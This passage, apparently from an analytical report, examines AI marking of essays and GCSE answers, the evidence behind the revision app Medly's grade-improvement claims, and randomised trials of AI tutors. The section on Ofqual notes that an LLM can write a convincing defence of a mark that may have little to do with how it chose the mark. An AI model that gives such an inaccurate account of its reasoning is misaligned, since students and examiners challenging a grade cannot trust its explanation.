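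Corsi and colleagues also found that the models gave higher marks to work with more complex sentences, while sentence complexity had no detectable effect on the human marks. Students who revise with a marker like that could learn to write more complex sentences for no benefit in the exam.

A separate study by Cardiff University and the University of Melbourne similarly concluded that generative AI can't mark university essays accurately (Cardiff University, *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education*, 2026). According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, the models were closest to human markers on middling essays, as in the psychology study. But they tended to be too generous, whereas the models that Corsi and colleagues tested were slightly too harsh overall. Harshness seems to depend on the model and the task, so a correction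 that works for one may make another's marks less accurate.

Several things could explain why Medly's English result is so much better, including the type of question. The example that Fox and colleagues print asks for a piece of creative writing, with 24 marks for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy. The marks for technical accuracy explicitly reward a range of vocabulary and sentence structures. A model that gives too much credit for style will distort the marks less there than on a psychology essay, where the marker mainly has to judge whether the student understands the subject.

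GCSE mark schemes are also more specific, describing each level for a particular kind of question. The psychology assignments covered 87 tasks in 50 modules, and the universities' marking criteria had to be general enough for all of them. Giving the models the full criteria didn't improve any model's marking, and made Gemini 3 Flash's considerably worse.

Some of the gap comes from how QWK is calculated. It measures disagreement relative to the disagreement expected by chance, so the same errors give a lower QWK when students' marks are bunched together. For example, the models' combined mark was off by 5.2 marks on average at both Cambridge and Nottingham, but Nottingham's marks were more tightly bunched, and its QWK was 0.42 against Cambridge's 0.61. Medly sampled answers from across the full range of attainment, which raises QWK. This sampling raises the examiners' score too, so it is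 still fair to compare R_A with R_H, but not to compare Medly's 0.75 directly with the universities' figures.

The psychology study also had only one official mark for each assignment, so it couldn't measure how closely a second human marker would have agreed with that mark. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies of psychology marking in which correlations between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The models' correlations with the official marks were within that range at Cambridge and near the bottom or below it at the other two universities.

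GCSE essays in history or English literature probably fall between these cases. They are shorter than university assignments and have more specific mark schemes, but examiners mark them largely for content. Until someone tests AI marking on these essays, neither the university studies nor Medly's English result is a reliable guide to its accuracy.

Since Medly's test, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better, but neither Medly, Durham nor the psychology study tested them. Any improvement would look small on Medly's measure, though. In English, even a perfect marker would score only about 0.06 higher than GPT-5.5 did.

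### Why Ofqual won't let AI award grades

Human examiners still mark every written GCSE and A-level exam in England. *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), the official guidance, describes most of them as current or former teachers, with an average of 20 years' teaching experience.

Ofqual's rules forbid exam boards from using AI as the only marker. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that this follows from Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which begins "A person". Ofqual would have to change its rules before AI could mark alone, even if models became more accurate.

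AI seems unlikely to mark GCSE answers as well as examiners do any time soon. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), written by two of its staff, says AI is "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It argues that LLMs may be biased against some groups of students, and that nobody can fully explain how a model arrives at a mark. This lack of explanation matters most when a student challenges a grade. An examiner can use the mark scheme to defend the decision. An LLM can also write a convincing defence, but it may have little to do with how the model chose the mark.

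Ofqual's staff also object that LLMs lack "true semantic understanding". This argument is weaker, because a regulator can measure how often models and people give the right mark without deciding what either understands.

Williamson (2026) argues in *Principles of AI use in marking* that agreement with human marks isn't enough on its own, since a model could reach the same marks for the wrong reasons, as the psychology study later suggested. She wants evidence for each qualification, and more evidence where AI has more influence on the final grade. She also warns that an LLM may give the same answer different marks on different occasions. This seems to be a smaller problem than it sounds, because the marks hardly changed when Corsi and colleagues had their models re-mark 165 assignments five times. But this consistency also means that asking the same model to check its own mark won't correct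 a mistake.

Ofqual is more enthusiastic about using AI to train examiners and check their work. Its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking, Schools Week reported in January 2026. AQA, England's biggest exam board, had already planned a trial of such checks for summer 2024. According to Tes, the trial would compare AI marks with those of senior markers and use the method to find examiners whose marking had gone wrong. A person still decides the grade, so a mistake by the AI leads only to an unnecessary check or a missed one.

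### Practice needs less certainty

None of these rules stops AI from marking practice work, and Medly isn't the only company offering it. No More Marking, a British assessment company, ran a trial of AI marking for GCSE English mocks with 14 schools in June and July 2026 and planned another with 50 schools that autumn, according to the company's *Double Marker*.

Marking errors matter less on practice questions than in a GCSE, where the grade can determine whether a student has to resit English or can take the A-level they want. A single practice mark has little effect, and the student will soon get another. Random errors also tend to average out. If the software is typically one mark out on a single answer, its average over 25 answers will typically be only 0.2 marks out, because the random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of answers. That is accurate enough to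 show that a student is weak at electricity and strong at forces.

Errors that always go in the same direction don't average out as a student answers more questions. If a marker pulls all marks towards the middle, weak students will keep getting marks that are too high. Students are also less likely than an exam board to notice, since most have no examiner's mark for comparison.

Some of the errors in the Durham study would be particularly discouraging for a student. Even when given the correct solution, all five models gave no marks to 12 answers that the human markers considered fully correct. Without a solution, the models sometimes rejected an answer over trivial rounding, such as 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4. When the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong solution, the models generally followed it and marked many correct answers wrong. A mistake in one of Medly's mark schemes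 could therefore affect every student who tries that question, so checking the question bank carefully may matter more than choosing between two good models.

Students learn more from the explanation than from the mark, and the marking tests show very little about the quality of explanations. A model can correctly give an answer 1 out of 2 and then tell the student that they lost the other mark for something they got right.

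## Do Medly's figures show that it raises grades?

Medly's figures don't show that it raises grades, because they don't compare students who used the app with similar students who didn't. The company has also run a randomised trial, which could answer the question, but it doesn't seem to have published any results.

In August 2026, Medly claimed that 74% of students who used its platform to revise for GCSEs improved by at least one grade, and 41% by two or more. It said the biggest gains were in physics, where grades rose by 46%, and English literature, where they rose by 43%. Salivio printed all four figures. The Next Web reported that the 74% and 41% figures came from a survey of Medly's own users, and that Medly's website attributed the 46% to English literature instead of physics. At least one version must be wrong, and outsiders can't tell which without the underlying data.

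The 74% refers to exams in summer 2025. A copy of Medly AI's website from December 2025 already said "74% of students improved grades during the 2025 exam season". Medly gives no footnote for this figure, although it uses one on the same page to explain how it worked out that its tutor costs 5% as much as private tuition.

### What Medly hasn't said about its survey

Medly doesn't appear to have said how many students it asked, how it chose them or how many replied. Chance alone could easily move the result by 6 percentage points in either direction with 200 replies, but by less than one point with 20,000. Even a large survey can be badly wrong if the students who reply are unusual.

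Medly also doesn't state the starting point. Students might have compared their final grade with a mock in November, a mock in March, a teacher's prediction or a test from the year before. An earlier starting point leaves more time for ordinary teaching to raise the grade. Students probably reported the grades themselves, since exam boards send results to schools, not revision apps. Most people remember their GCSE grades but may remember mock grades less accurately.

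"Improved by at least one grade" could refer to one subject, to a student's average, or to any subject the student took. The last would be a much easier standard to meet. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of going up a grade in each of three subjects, and the results are independent. The chance of going up in at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Results in different subjects tend to rise and fall together, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 40%.

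The percentage rises are even harder to interpret. Going up one grade is a 100% rise for a student on grade 1 but only a 12.5% rise for a student on grade 8. The percentage also depends on the method of averaging. If one student goes from 1 to 2 and another from 8 to 9, their average grade rises by 22%, from 4.5 to 5.5, but the average of their two percentage rises is 56%.

If Medly means that the average physics grade rose by 46%, a group that started with an average of grade 5 would have finished on 7.3. That would be an unusually large improvement, especially because most pupils who take physics as a separate GCSE are already strong. Medly may have measured something else, such as marks on its own practice questions.

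Jung, Medly's chief executive, said in a statement printed by UKTN that most students using Medly had gone up by "at least an entire grade". The survey doesn't support that claim, because the students who replied may not represent all users. Medly AI made a bolder claim in October 2024, when it credited the platform with "helping over 10,000 students improve their GCSE scores". The app had been through only one summer of GCSEs by then. The company probably counted its users and assumed that they had all improved.

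### Grades usually rise after mocks

Pupils tend to do better in the real exams than in their mocks, because by then they have finished the course and had months more to revise. Aimhigher West Midlands, which encourages young people to go on to university, measured this when it arranged one-to-one online tutoring by university students. Aimhigher West Midlands' *My Tutor 2018 Results* (2019) and Aimhigher West Midlands' *My Tutor 2019 Results* (2020) give the average change in grade between the mock and the final exam:

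| Year | Learners and schools | No tutoring | Half a term of tutoring | Full term of tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 398 learners, 29 schools | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1 |
| 2019 | 258 learners, 21 schools | +0.5 | +0.7 | +1 |

Pupils without tutoring therefore gained about half a grade on average. If none of them dropped a grade and none rose by more than one, about half of them improved. Real results vary more than that, but the share was probably near half. The samples are small and come from one programme, and the tutored pupils may have been more motivated, so the table is better evidence of how much pupils usually gain than of how much tutoring adds.

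Medly's figures imply an average gain of a little over one grade. The survey suggests that 33% of students went up by exactly one grade (74% minus 41%) and 41% by at least two. If nobody fell and nobody gained more than two grades, the average is:

0.33 × 1 + 0.41 × 2 = 1.15 grades

This is more than twice what Aimhigher's untutored pupils gained, and slightly more than pupils gained from a full term with a human tutor. It would be impressive if the two groups of pupils were alike and both organisations had measured improvement in the same way, but there are good reasons to doubt that the pupils were alike.

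Medly's users chose to revise with an app, and many of them or their parents paid for it, so they were probably keener than average. Comparing heavy users with light users wouldn't solve this problem, because the heavy users are likely to be more determined.

Some pupils also sign up because a mock went badly. A bad result is usually due in part to bad luck, such as a cold or an unlucky choice of questions, that is unlikely to recur, so the next result tends to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose mock and final grades have a correlation of 0.8 and are equally spread out. Pupils whose mock was two grades below their group's average will then finish, on average, 1.6 grades below the group's final average, a relative gain of 0.4 of a grade without any help.

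The simplest way to see how much this matters is to subtract what would have happened anyway. Suppose 60% of comparable pupils gain a grade without Medly (an invented figure). Then the app can explain at most 14 percentage points of the result:

74% − 60% = 14 percentage points

If the figure for comparable pupils is 50%, the app could account for up to 24 percentage points of the 74%, but if it's 70%, the app could account for at most 4. Medly hasn't published this figure, and without it readers can learn almost nothing from the 74% about the app's effect on grades.

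Even the 14 points could disappear if students whose grades improved were more willing to answer the survey. For example, 1,000 students might use Medly and 600 of them gain a grade, just as they would have without it. If 20% of those 600 reply but only 10% of the other 400 do, Medly receives 120 replies from students who improved and 40 from students who didn't. The improvement rate among the 160 who replied would be 75%, even though the app had no effect.

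Some biases work against Medly, though they are probably smaller than those in its favour. A student who already had a 9 in the mock can't improve, and one who kept a 7 but would have slipped to a 6 without Medly counts as a failure.

Human tutoring companies publish the same kind of figure. Spires, an online tutoring company, says that 97% of its GCSE students improved in 2025, by an average of 2.4 grades. That average is about twice Medly's, but the difference could just as easily be due to Spires counting from an earlier starting point or having more motivated customers as to better teaching.

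### Medly's own trial

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. Medly's trial involves more than 1,000 pupils in lower-attaining schools. In August 2026, Tech.eu wrote that the company "is conducting" the trial, while Salivio and The Next Web described it as complete.

Both could be right. GCSE results came out on 20 August, the day after Medly's announcement. If the trial uses real GCSE grades, the pupils could have finished using the app before the researchers had results to analyse.

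Medly doesn't seem to have published a protocol or named an independent evaluator, and the trial has no obvious public registration. A registration is a dated record, ideally filed before the trial starts, of what the researchers will measure and how. Other trials in the field have one. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, a trial of a rival AI tutor in UK classrooms, is listed in a public registry for social science experiments. The registry entry for *A cluster randomised trial evaluating the effectiveness of ED formative assessment programme*, an older trial of a GCSE maths programme, gives the funder (the Education Endowment Foundation), the contact (a professor at Manchester Metropolitan University), the exam and the year group.

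Registration matters because it stops researchers from choosing the most flattering result afterwards. Suppose the app had no effect and Medly tested each of its nine main subjects separately. If the subjects were independent, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one showed a statistically significant benefit. Announcing only that subject's result would be accurate but very misleading, because it would leave out the other tests.

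The lack of results isn't suspicious yet, as evaluations of school trials often take a year or more to appear. Medly also deserves some credit for running a trial. According to the Jacobs Foundation (2025), citing an earlier global report on education, 7% of UK education technology companies had run one.

### What could a trial of 1,000 pupils detect?

Suppose Medly assigned 1,000 pupils individually, with 500 in each group. The smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect is roughly:

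2.8 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.18 SD

The square root is the typical random error in the difference between the two groups, in standard deviations. The 2.8 comes from researchers' usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

A good test at the start lets researchers detect smaller effects, because they can adjust for existing differences between pupils. If scores on that test have a correlation of 0.7 with final exam scores, the smallest detectable effect falls from 0.18 to about 0.13 SD (0.18 × √(1 − 0.7²)).

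Assigning whole schools has the opposite effect. Pupils in the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so their results resemble each other and each extra pupil adds less information. The detectable effect grows by a factor of:

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 20 schools of 50 pupils and a ρ of 0.15, the factor is about 2.9, and the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 SD or more. Its 1,000 pupils would give about as much precision as 120 pupils assigned individually. Using scores from a good starting test would recover some of the lost precision. Medly hasn't said which design it used, so "more than 1,000 pupils" could describe a fairly sensitive trial or a very weak one.

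Most things that schools try have small effects. Eedi, a British maths platform, cites a benchmark from the researcher Matthew Kraft that puts the typical effect in education trials at about 0.10 SD. If Medly's true effect were that size, an individually randomised trial of 1,000 pupils with no starting test would have about a 35% chance of detecting it. A trial would need more than 3,000 pupils to reach the usual 80%.

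Much bigger trials have also been inconclusive. The University of York's *Trials testing new educational methods in schools often fail* (2019) describes a review of 141 large trials in the UK and the US, involving more than a million students. About 40% produced no useful evidence on whether the method had worked. If Medly's trial finds no significant effect, the app may still be useful. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data, will show whether the trial has ruled out a worthwhile benefit or was too small to tell.

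The trial is better suited to testing the much larger effect that Medly's marketing suggests. GCSE grades in a subject have a standard deviation of roughly two grades, so 0.18 SD is about a third of a grade. If the app had caused the whole average gain of 1.15 grades, its effect would be nearly 0.6 SD. Subtracting the half-grade that Aimhigher's pupils gained without tutoring would still leave about 0.3 SD. A trial that assigned 1,000 pupils individually should easily detect an effect of that size.

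The pupils in the trial may use the app much less than Medly's customers do, though. To keep the comparison fair, researchers normally count everyone they assigned to the app, including pupils who never open it. If the app raises its users' scores by 0.3 SD but only half the pupils use it, the trial's estimate will be about 0.15 SD. The lower figure is more useful to a school deciding whether to buy Medly, because its pupils won't all use the app either. A motivated student revising at home might gain more.

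A good result would also apply only to the version that the pupils used. Medly plans to replace the models behind its tutor with its own, which might teach better or worse. Apfel (2026) reports in *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* that American schools already find it hard to know whether a product still works as well as it did, because companies update their AI features behind the scenes.

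### Other companies' evidence is often no better

A pilot paid for by the Department for Education found similar problems elsewhere in the industry. Lucas (2026) reported in September, in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'*, that many companies made claims about their products but most of the claims were "impossible to substantiate". The evidence was often fragmented and often didn't match what schools needed.

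The Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body for teachers, ran the pilot through a new EdTech Evidence Board. Between April 2025 and March 2026, companies submitted portfolios of evidence and trained reviewers judged them against fixed criteria, according to the College's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026). Seven board members were then responsible for ratifying the reviewers' decisions, according to the College's *EdTech Evidence Board appointed board announcement*.

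The College described the participants only as "a small number" of organisations, so the pilot can't show what proportion of all companies make unsupported claims. It also assessed the companies' paperwork rather than their products, so a useful app with a poor portfolio would do badly. But companies that agree to let reviewers examine their evidence probably have more of it than others, so the industry as a whole may be worse. The finding isn't a verdict on Medly, although Medly's 74% figure would be hard to substantiate from what the company has published.

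Part of the explanation is that good evidence is expensive. The Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evidence Board Project* reports that companies said cost and complexity put them off gathering it. Customers also rarely insist on it. In a survey of teachers and administrators in 17 American states, which the Jacobs Foundation also cites, only 11% had asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product. A company can survey its users for almost nothing and put the result on its homepage the same week, while a trial costs far more and might find no effect.

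Ministers plan a certification scheme to help schools choose education technology. Kenney (2026) reported in October in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* that details were scarce and that it was unclear whether companies would have to take part. A scheme for schools might not change much for Medly's main customers, who are students and parents buying subscriptions themselves.

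## What have trials of other AI tutors found?

Most trials have found that pupils learn a little more with an AI tutor, as long as the software makes them do the thinking themselves. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) averaged 14 earlier experiments and found an effect size of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), or about three months of progress. But most of the large trials took place in classrooms, where a teacher could keep pupils working, while a 16-year-old revising at home with Medly has no teacher to do that.

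### What human tutors achieve

One-to-one tuition from a person adds about five months of progress on average, according to *One to one tuition*, a summary of 123 studies that the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity, last updated in July 2021.

Researchers have mainly tested AI tutors in maths, where human tuition adds only two months of progress, compared with six in literacy. Five months is therefore the wrong figure for judging most of them. Some AI tutors have matched the two-month gain, which is equivalent to an effect size of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Human tuition also adds less in secondary schools (four months) than in primary schools (six).

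The charity rates this evidence as moderate. Many of the studies had no independent evaluator, and organisations connected with a tutoring scheme tend to report larger effects. Results also varied widely between studies, and the charity couldn't explain why. Contractor and Reyes cite a separate review of structured human tutoring, which found an average effect of 0.29 SD, or about four months. Human tuition clearly works, but the five-month estimate may be slightly too high.

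It also takes more time than many pupils spend with an app. The best results came from sessions of about 30 minutes, three to five times a week, for up to ten weeks. Ten weeks at that rate is 15 to 25 hours.

### An AI tutor with a person checking every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of the AI tutor LearnLM, an LLM that Google had trained further for teaching. The British maths platform Eedi and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind ran the trial in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools.

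Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option reflects a particular misconception. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the software gave help and then asked the same question again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive pre-written hints about their mistakes. The other 74 had written chats with either a human tutor or LearnLM, chosen at random for each chat.

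LearnLM received the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. Its instructions were to ask guiding questions and not reveal the answer, which is also how Medly describes its own tutor. A qualified teacher read every message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it.

| Pupils who answered correctly | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a teacher checking |
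|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later attempt in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Results on the next unit are the best test of learning, because the other measure had pupils retry a question they had just discussed. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points on the next unit, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may be equally good. The evidence for its ten-point lead over pre-written hints is much stronger. Both leads were measured on a single multiple-choice question on the same platform, and Eedi itself called the trial "a small first study".

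The teachers sent about 74% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors and nothing harmful. Teachers most often stepped in because of pace, and about 44% of their edits were attempts to stop LearnLM from exasperating the pupil. One teacher described children who had got the answer and wanted to leave, while LearnLM kept probing why it was right.

At home, no teacher would cut that conversation short. The trial is good evidence for an AI tutor working with a teacher, but it can't show how many pupils would give up on the unedited version. It is also weak evidence for essay subjects, because LearnLM's maths questions had a definite right answer and a known misconception to work from, unlike a weak paragraph about *Macbeth*.

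Eedi and DeepMind began a larger trial in April 2026, with 1,525 pupils in ten UK schools over 12 weeks, according to Eedi's *Launched*. It has four groups:

- fixed practice questions and videos
- a human tutor
- an AI tutor that knows the question and the likely misconception
- an AI tutor that also knows the pupil's history, such as earlier misconceptions

Each pupil stays in one group throughout, so this trial can measure effects that build up over a term. Pupils take STAR Maths, an independent standardised test, before and after the trial.

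The researchers mainly want to compare the two AI tutors, according to the trial's registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*. With the 1,200 pupils they originally planned, they expected a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD and a 99% chance of detecting 0.2 SD. Eedi promised results in summer 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any by early December. A good result still wouldn't show that the AI can teach alone, because a human tutor again checks every message.

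Another trial of Eedi will run through the 2026–27 school year, with about 5,900 pupils in 236 classes. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of policies to reduce poverty, says in *Bridging the Gap* that the trial will look particularly at pupils from low-income families. Pupils will use the software until the end of June 2027, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Bridging the Gap*, so results are unlikely before the second half of that year.

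### A chatbot in a teacher's lesson

Google has also tested Guided Learning, a feature of its Gemini chatbot that takes users through a problem with questions instead of solving it for them. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

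Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on a test that a separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, partly because the researchers randomised whole classes. The true effect could be close to zero or larger than that of a human tutor. About 7% of enrolled pupils are missing from the final sample of 1,637 listed in the AEA RCT Registry, a fairly small loss for a school trial.

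*Teaching with Gemini* equates the 0.26 SD gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 extra years of school. On the Education Endowment Foundation's scale, the same gain would be about three months. The conversions differ so much because pupils in poorer countries typically improve by much less in a school year.

Classes averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for. This surprised them, because voluntary use of new educational software often stays at around 5%. Pupils focused on getting direct answers in only 5% of conversations. Having a partner at the same screen and a teacher in the room probably explains much of both results.

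The comparison classes carried on with ordinary lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of Gemini, pair work, class discussion and lessons planned around a device. It can't show how much Gemini contributed. The researchers said the teachers were as essential as the software.

### How much does the LLM add?

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that comes closer to isolating the LLM's effect. More than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee spent one maths lesson in March 2026 on a platform called NUMI. They all had the same videos, practice questions, feedback and worked solutions, but only some had an LLM tutor, which avoided giving answers. The researchers also required some pupils, chosen at random, to get three questions right in a row before moving on.

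The pupils with the LLM worked more slowly and completed about one fewer question in the first exercise, but they recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. In a test about a week later, the LLM helped most when pupils also had to get three questions right in a row. In that group, pupils with the LLM scored about three percentage points higher on the first type of question they had practised, but no higher on the equivalent question they hadn't practised.

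Three points is about as much as pupils gained from the practice itself, which is respectable for one lesson. But the result was only marginally significant, and it was the strongest of several that the researchers examined. The best evidence is therefore that an LLM adds a small benefit to decent practice software, and possibly none.

Software can also help without an LLM. Maths-Whizz, a programme for primary schools, estimates each pupil's "maths age" and adjusts the level, pace and order of activities to match. Its evaluators call it "AI-enabled" but don't mention an LLM, and this kind of adaptation doesn't need one. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 10,369 pupils in 63 English primary schools. In each school, some year groups used it and others didn't.

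Pupils who were offered Maths-Whizz made one extra month of progress. They used it for an average of 32 minutes a week, short of the recommended 45 to 60, according to the Education Endowment Foundation, which paid for the trial. Those minutes came on top of normal maths lessons, so some of the gain may come from extra practice. Maths-Whizz still did well enough to earn the charity's recommendation, which goes to only around 10% of the programmes it evaluates.

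Eedi's platform has also had a longer trial. Its standard support at the time was pre-written hints and chats with human tutors. The trial followed 2,901 pupils aged 11 and 12 in 20 UK schools, and Eedi (2025) reported two months of extra progress after the first year. After two years the effect was 0.30 SD, or about four months, even though most of the comparison schools used another maths platform, according to Eedi. An outside organisation ran the trial, but these results come from the company's summaries. Pupils who used Eedi regularly gained four months in the first year, but regular users are probably keener, which is also a weakness of Medly's survey.

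Choosing the right practice questions may matter as much as having a good chatbot. Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested this in a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei, described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Every student had the same LLM tutor, which was instructed to withhold answers until the student had made a serious effort. Half the students worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem based on the student's attempts, changes to their code and conversations with the tutor.

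At the end, the students took a written exam with no digital devices. Those with the personalised order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. They completed no more problems than the others but spent longer on them. The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 students who started, leaving out those who dropped out or whom the researchers suspected of cheating. Dropout rates were similar in the two groups.

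Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling, which would be a large gain for a five-month course. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". On the Education Endowment Foundation's scale, 0.15 SD would be about two months. The students had volunteered for the course, and many were highly motivated and had well-educated parents, according to The Hechinger Report.

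Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot helped. The trial does support using a student's record to decide what they should practise next, and Medly says it does this. But Medly's method may be less effective, because the company describes choosing topics a student is weak in, while the Taipei algorithm chose how hard the next problem within a topic should be.

### How an AI tutor can harm learning

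A pupil can solve more problems with an AI and still learn less if the AI does the part of the work that would have taught them. Researchers call this cognitive offloading, and concern about it has led to a £2.5 million fund for research on it among pupils.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial, in which nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey practised maths problems and then took an exam without AI. The experiment ran in autumn 2023 over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost. One group practised without AI, a second used GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, and a third used a tutor version of GPT-4 that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of full solutions.

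During practice, pupils' grades were 48% higher with ordinary GPT-4 and 127% higher with the tutor version than without AI. In the exam, pupils who had used ordinary GPT-4 got grades 17% lower than those who had practised without AI (about 42 marks instead of 50, for example). Many had used it as what Bastani and colleagues call a "crutch" and couldn't do the problems without it.

The tutor version largely prevented the harm. Pupils who used it improved their practice scores enormously, but they did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised alone, KQED reported. Companies that offer AI tutors can easily measure how well students do inside the app, but this experiment shows why those scores are poor evidence of learning.

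Nobody knows why the tutor version didn't help. Oreopoulos and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Turkish experiment, suggest that pupils may have lost interest when they realised it wouldn't give them the answers. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current ones make far fewer mistakes in school maths. Their hints should therefore be better, but pupils also have more reason to copy their answers.

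Later experiments mostly support guided help. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly varied how people used the same AI tool, for example by telling the AI to withhold answers or requiring users to take notes. In four of them, the more guided version led to scores 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, it made no clear difference.

Even an ordinary chatbot can help if people use it to understand things. In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those who could use AI scored 0.28 SD higher in a test straight afterwards. A week later they were 0.21 SD ahead, though that lead could be due to chance.

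The students who had ChatGPT do the writing handed in much better essays, but their advantage had gone when they wrote another essay without AI a week later. This fits the idea of offloading, but there were probably fewer than ten of these students, and they had chosen how to use the AI. A larger study of Chinese secondary pupils, which Contractor and Reyes also describe, found a similar pattern. AI users who rushed through their homework accounted for most of the loss in exam scores, while those who took as long as pupils without AI did just as well.

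These experiments don't show how often students offload their work when nobody is watching. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of offloading in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an American maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school pupils spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to the time they spent on graph problems. The fall was 27% among college students and 9% among middle-school pupils, with no detectable change among the youngest group, who were about ten.

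The researchers also compared supervised and unsupervised placement tests for college students. The time gap between word problems and graph problems grew only in the unsupervised tests, so students hadn't just become faster at word problems. In supervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student's chance of a right answer would drop from 60%, for example, to about 53%.

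This result is worrying for anyone who expects teenagers to use AI sensibly at home, but it doesn't come from a trial. ALEKS didn't record whether students used AI, and the fall in the odds could be as small as 2% or as large as 44%. The researchers also didn't measure what high-school pupils remembered, although that group's study time fell the most.

### Do weaker or stronger pupils gain more?

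Human tuition tends to help low-attaining pupils most, and in England it typically gives extra benefits to those eligible for free school meals. AI tutors have had mixed results.

In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more from Gemini. Its effect rose by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each additional SD in a pupil's starting score. If the average effect applies to a pupil with an average starting score, a pupil who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and a pupil who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The researchers suspect that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with technology held weaker pupils back.

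Maths-Whizz, by contrast, helped poorer pupils more. Those eligible for free school meals gained two months of progress instead of one. In Taipei, beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations from the personalised order of problems, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

One possible explanation is that Maths-Whizz and the Taipei algorithm chose the next task for the pupil, while Gemini's users had to keep a written conversation going, which is harder for someone who struggles to read or doesn't know what to ask. The trials differ in too many other ways to settle this, and being poor isn't the same as having low grades. If the explanation is right, Medly's weakest users may benefit more from its choice of questions than from its chat.

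### How similar are these trials to revising at home?

None of these trials tested a 16-year-old preparing for GCSEs alone. They also differ in the amount of help pupils had from adults and in how long they used the software:

| Product | Did pupils use an LLM? | Setting | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM on Eedi, UK | Yes, with a teacher checking | Maths lessons | Seven weeks | 10 points above pre-written hints on the next unit |
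| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Yes | Teacher-led lessons, in pairs | About 15 hours over eight weeks | +0.26 SD |
| NUMI, US | Yes | One maths lesson | One lesson | About +3 points on one practised question, with the three-in-a-row rule |
| Maths-Whizz, England | Apparently not | Primary schools | 32 minutes a week | +1 month |
| GPT-4, Turkey | Yes | School practice sessions | Six hours | Exam grades 17% lower, or no change with the tutor version |
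| Python course, Taiwan | Yes, in both groups | Voluntary course | Five months | +0.15 SD from personalised practice |

The Python course is the closest match to Medly. Its students were teenagers who had chosen to take part, practised online over several months, and finished with a written exam that counted towards something they wanted. Unlike Medly users, though, they had compulsory homework in every module. The platform also disabled copy and paste to keep them from using other tools, whereas a Medly user can open ChatGPT in another tab.

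A trial of a single lesson gives a tutor little time to help, but in a trial lasting months, pupils may get bored and stop using it. Most studies have been too short to show whether they do. Chung and colleagues cite a review of 44 studies of how ChatGPT affects learning, only 13 of which lasted longer than eight weeks.

Boredom is a bigger risk at home than at school. Pupils in the Maths-Whizz trial did little more than half an hour a week even with their schools encouraging them, and some Medly subscribers may well do less. Others will do far more than any pupil in these trials, especially in the weeks before their exams. An average from a school trial could be too high for subscribers who do little and too low for those who do a lot.

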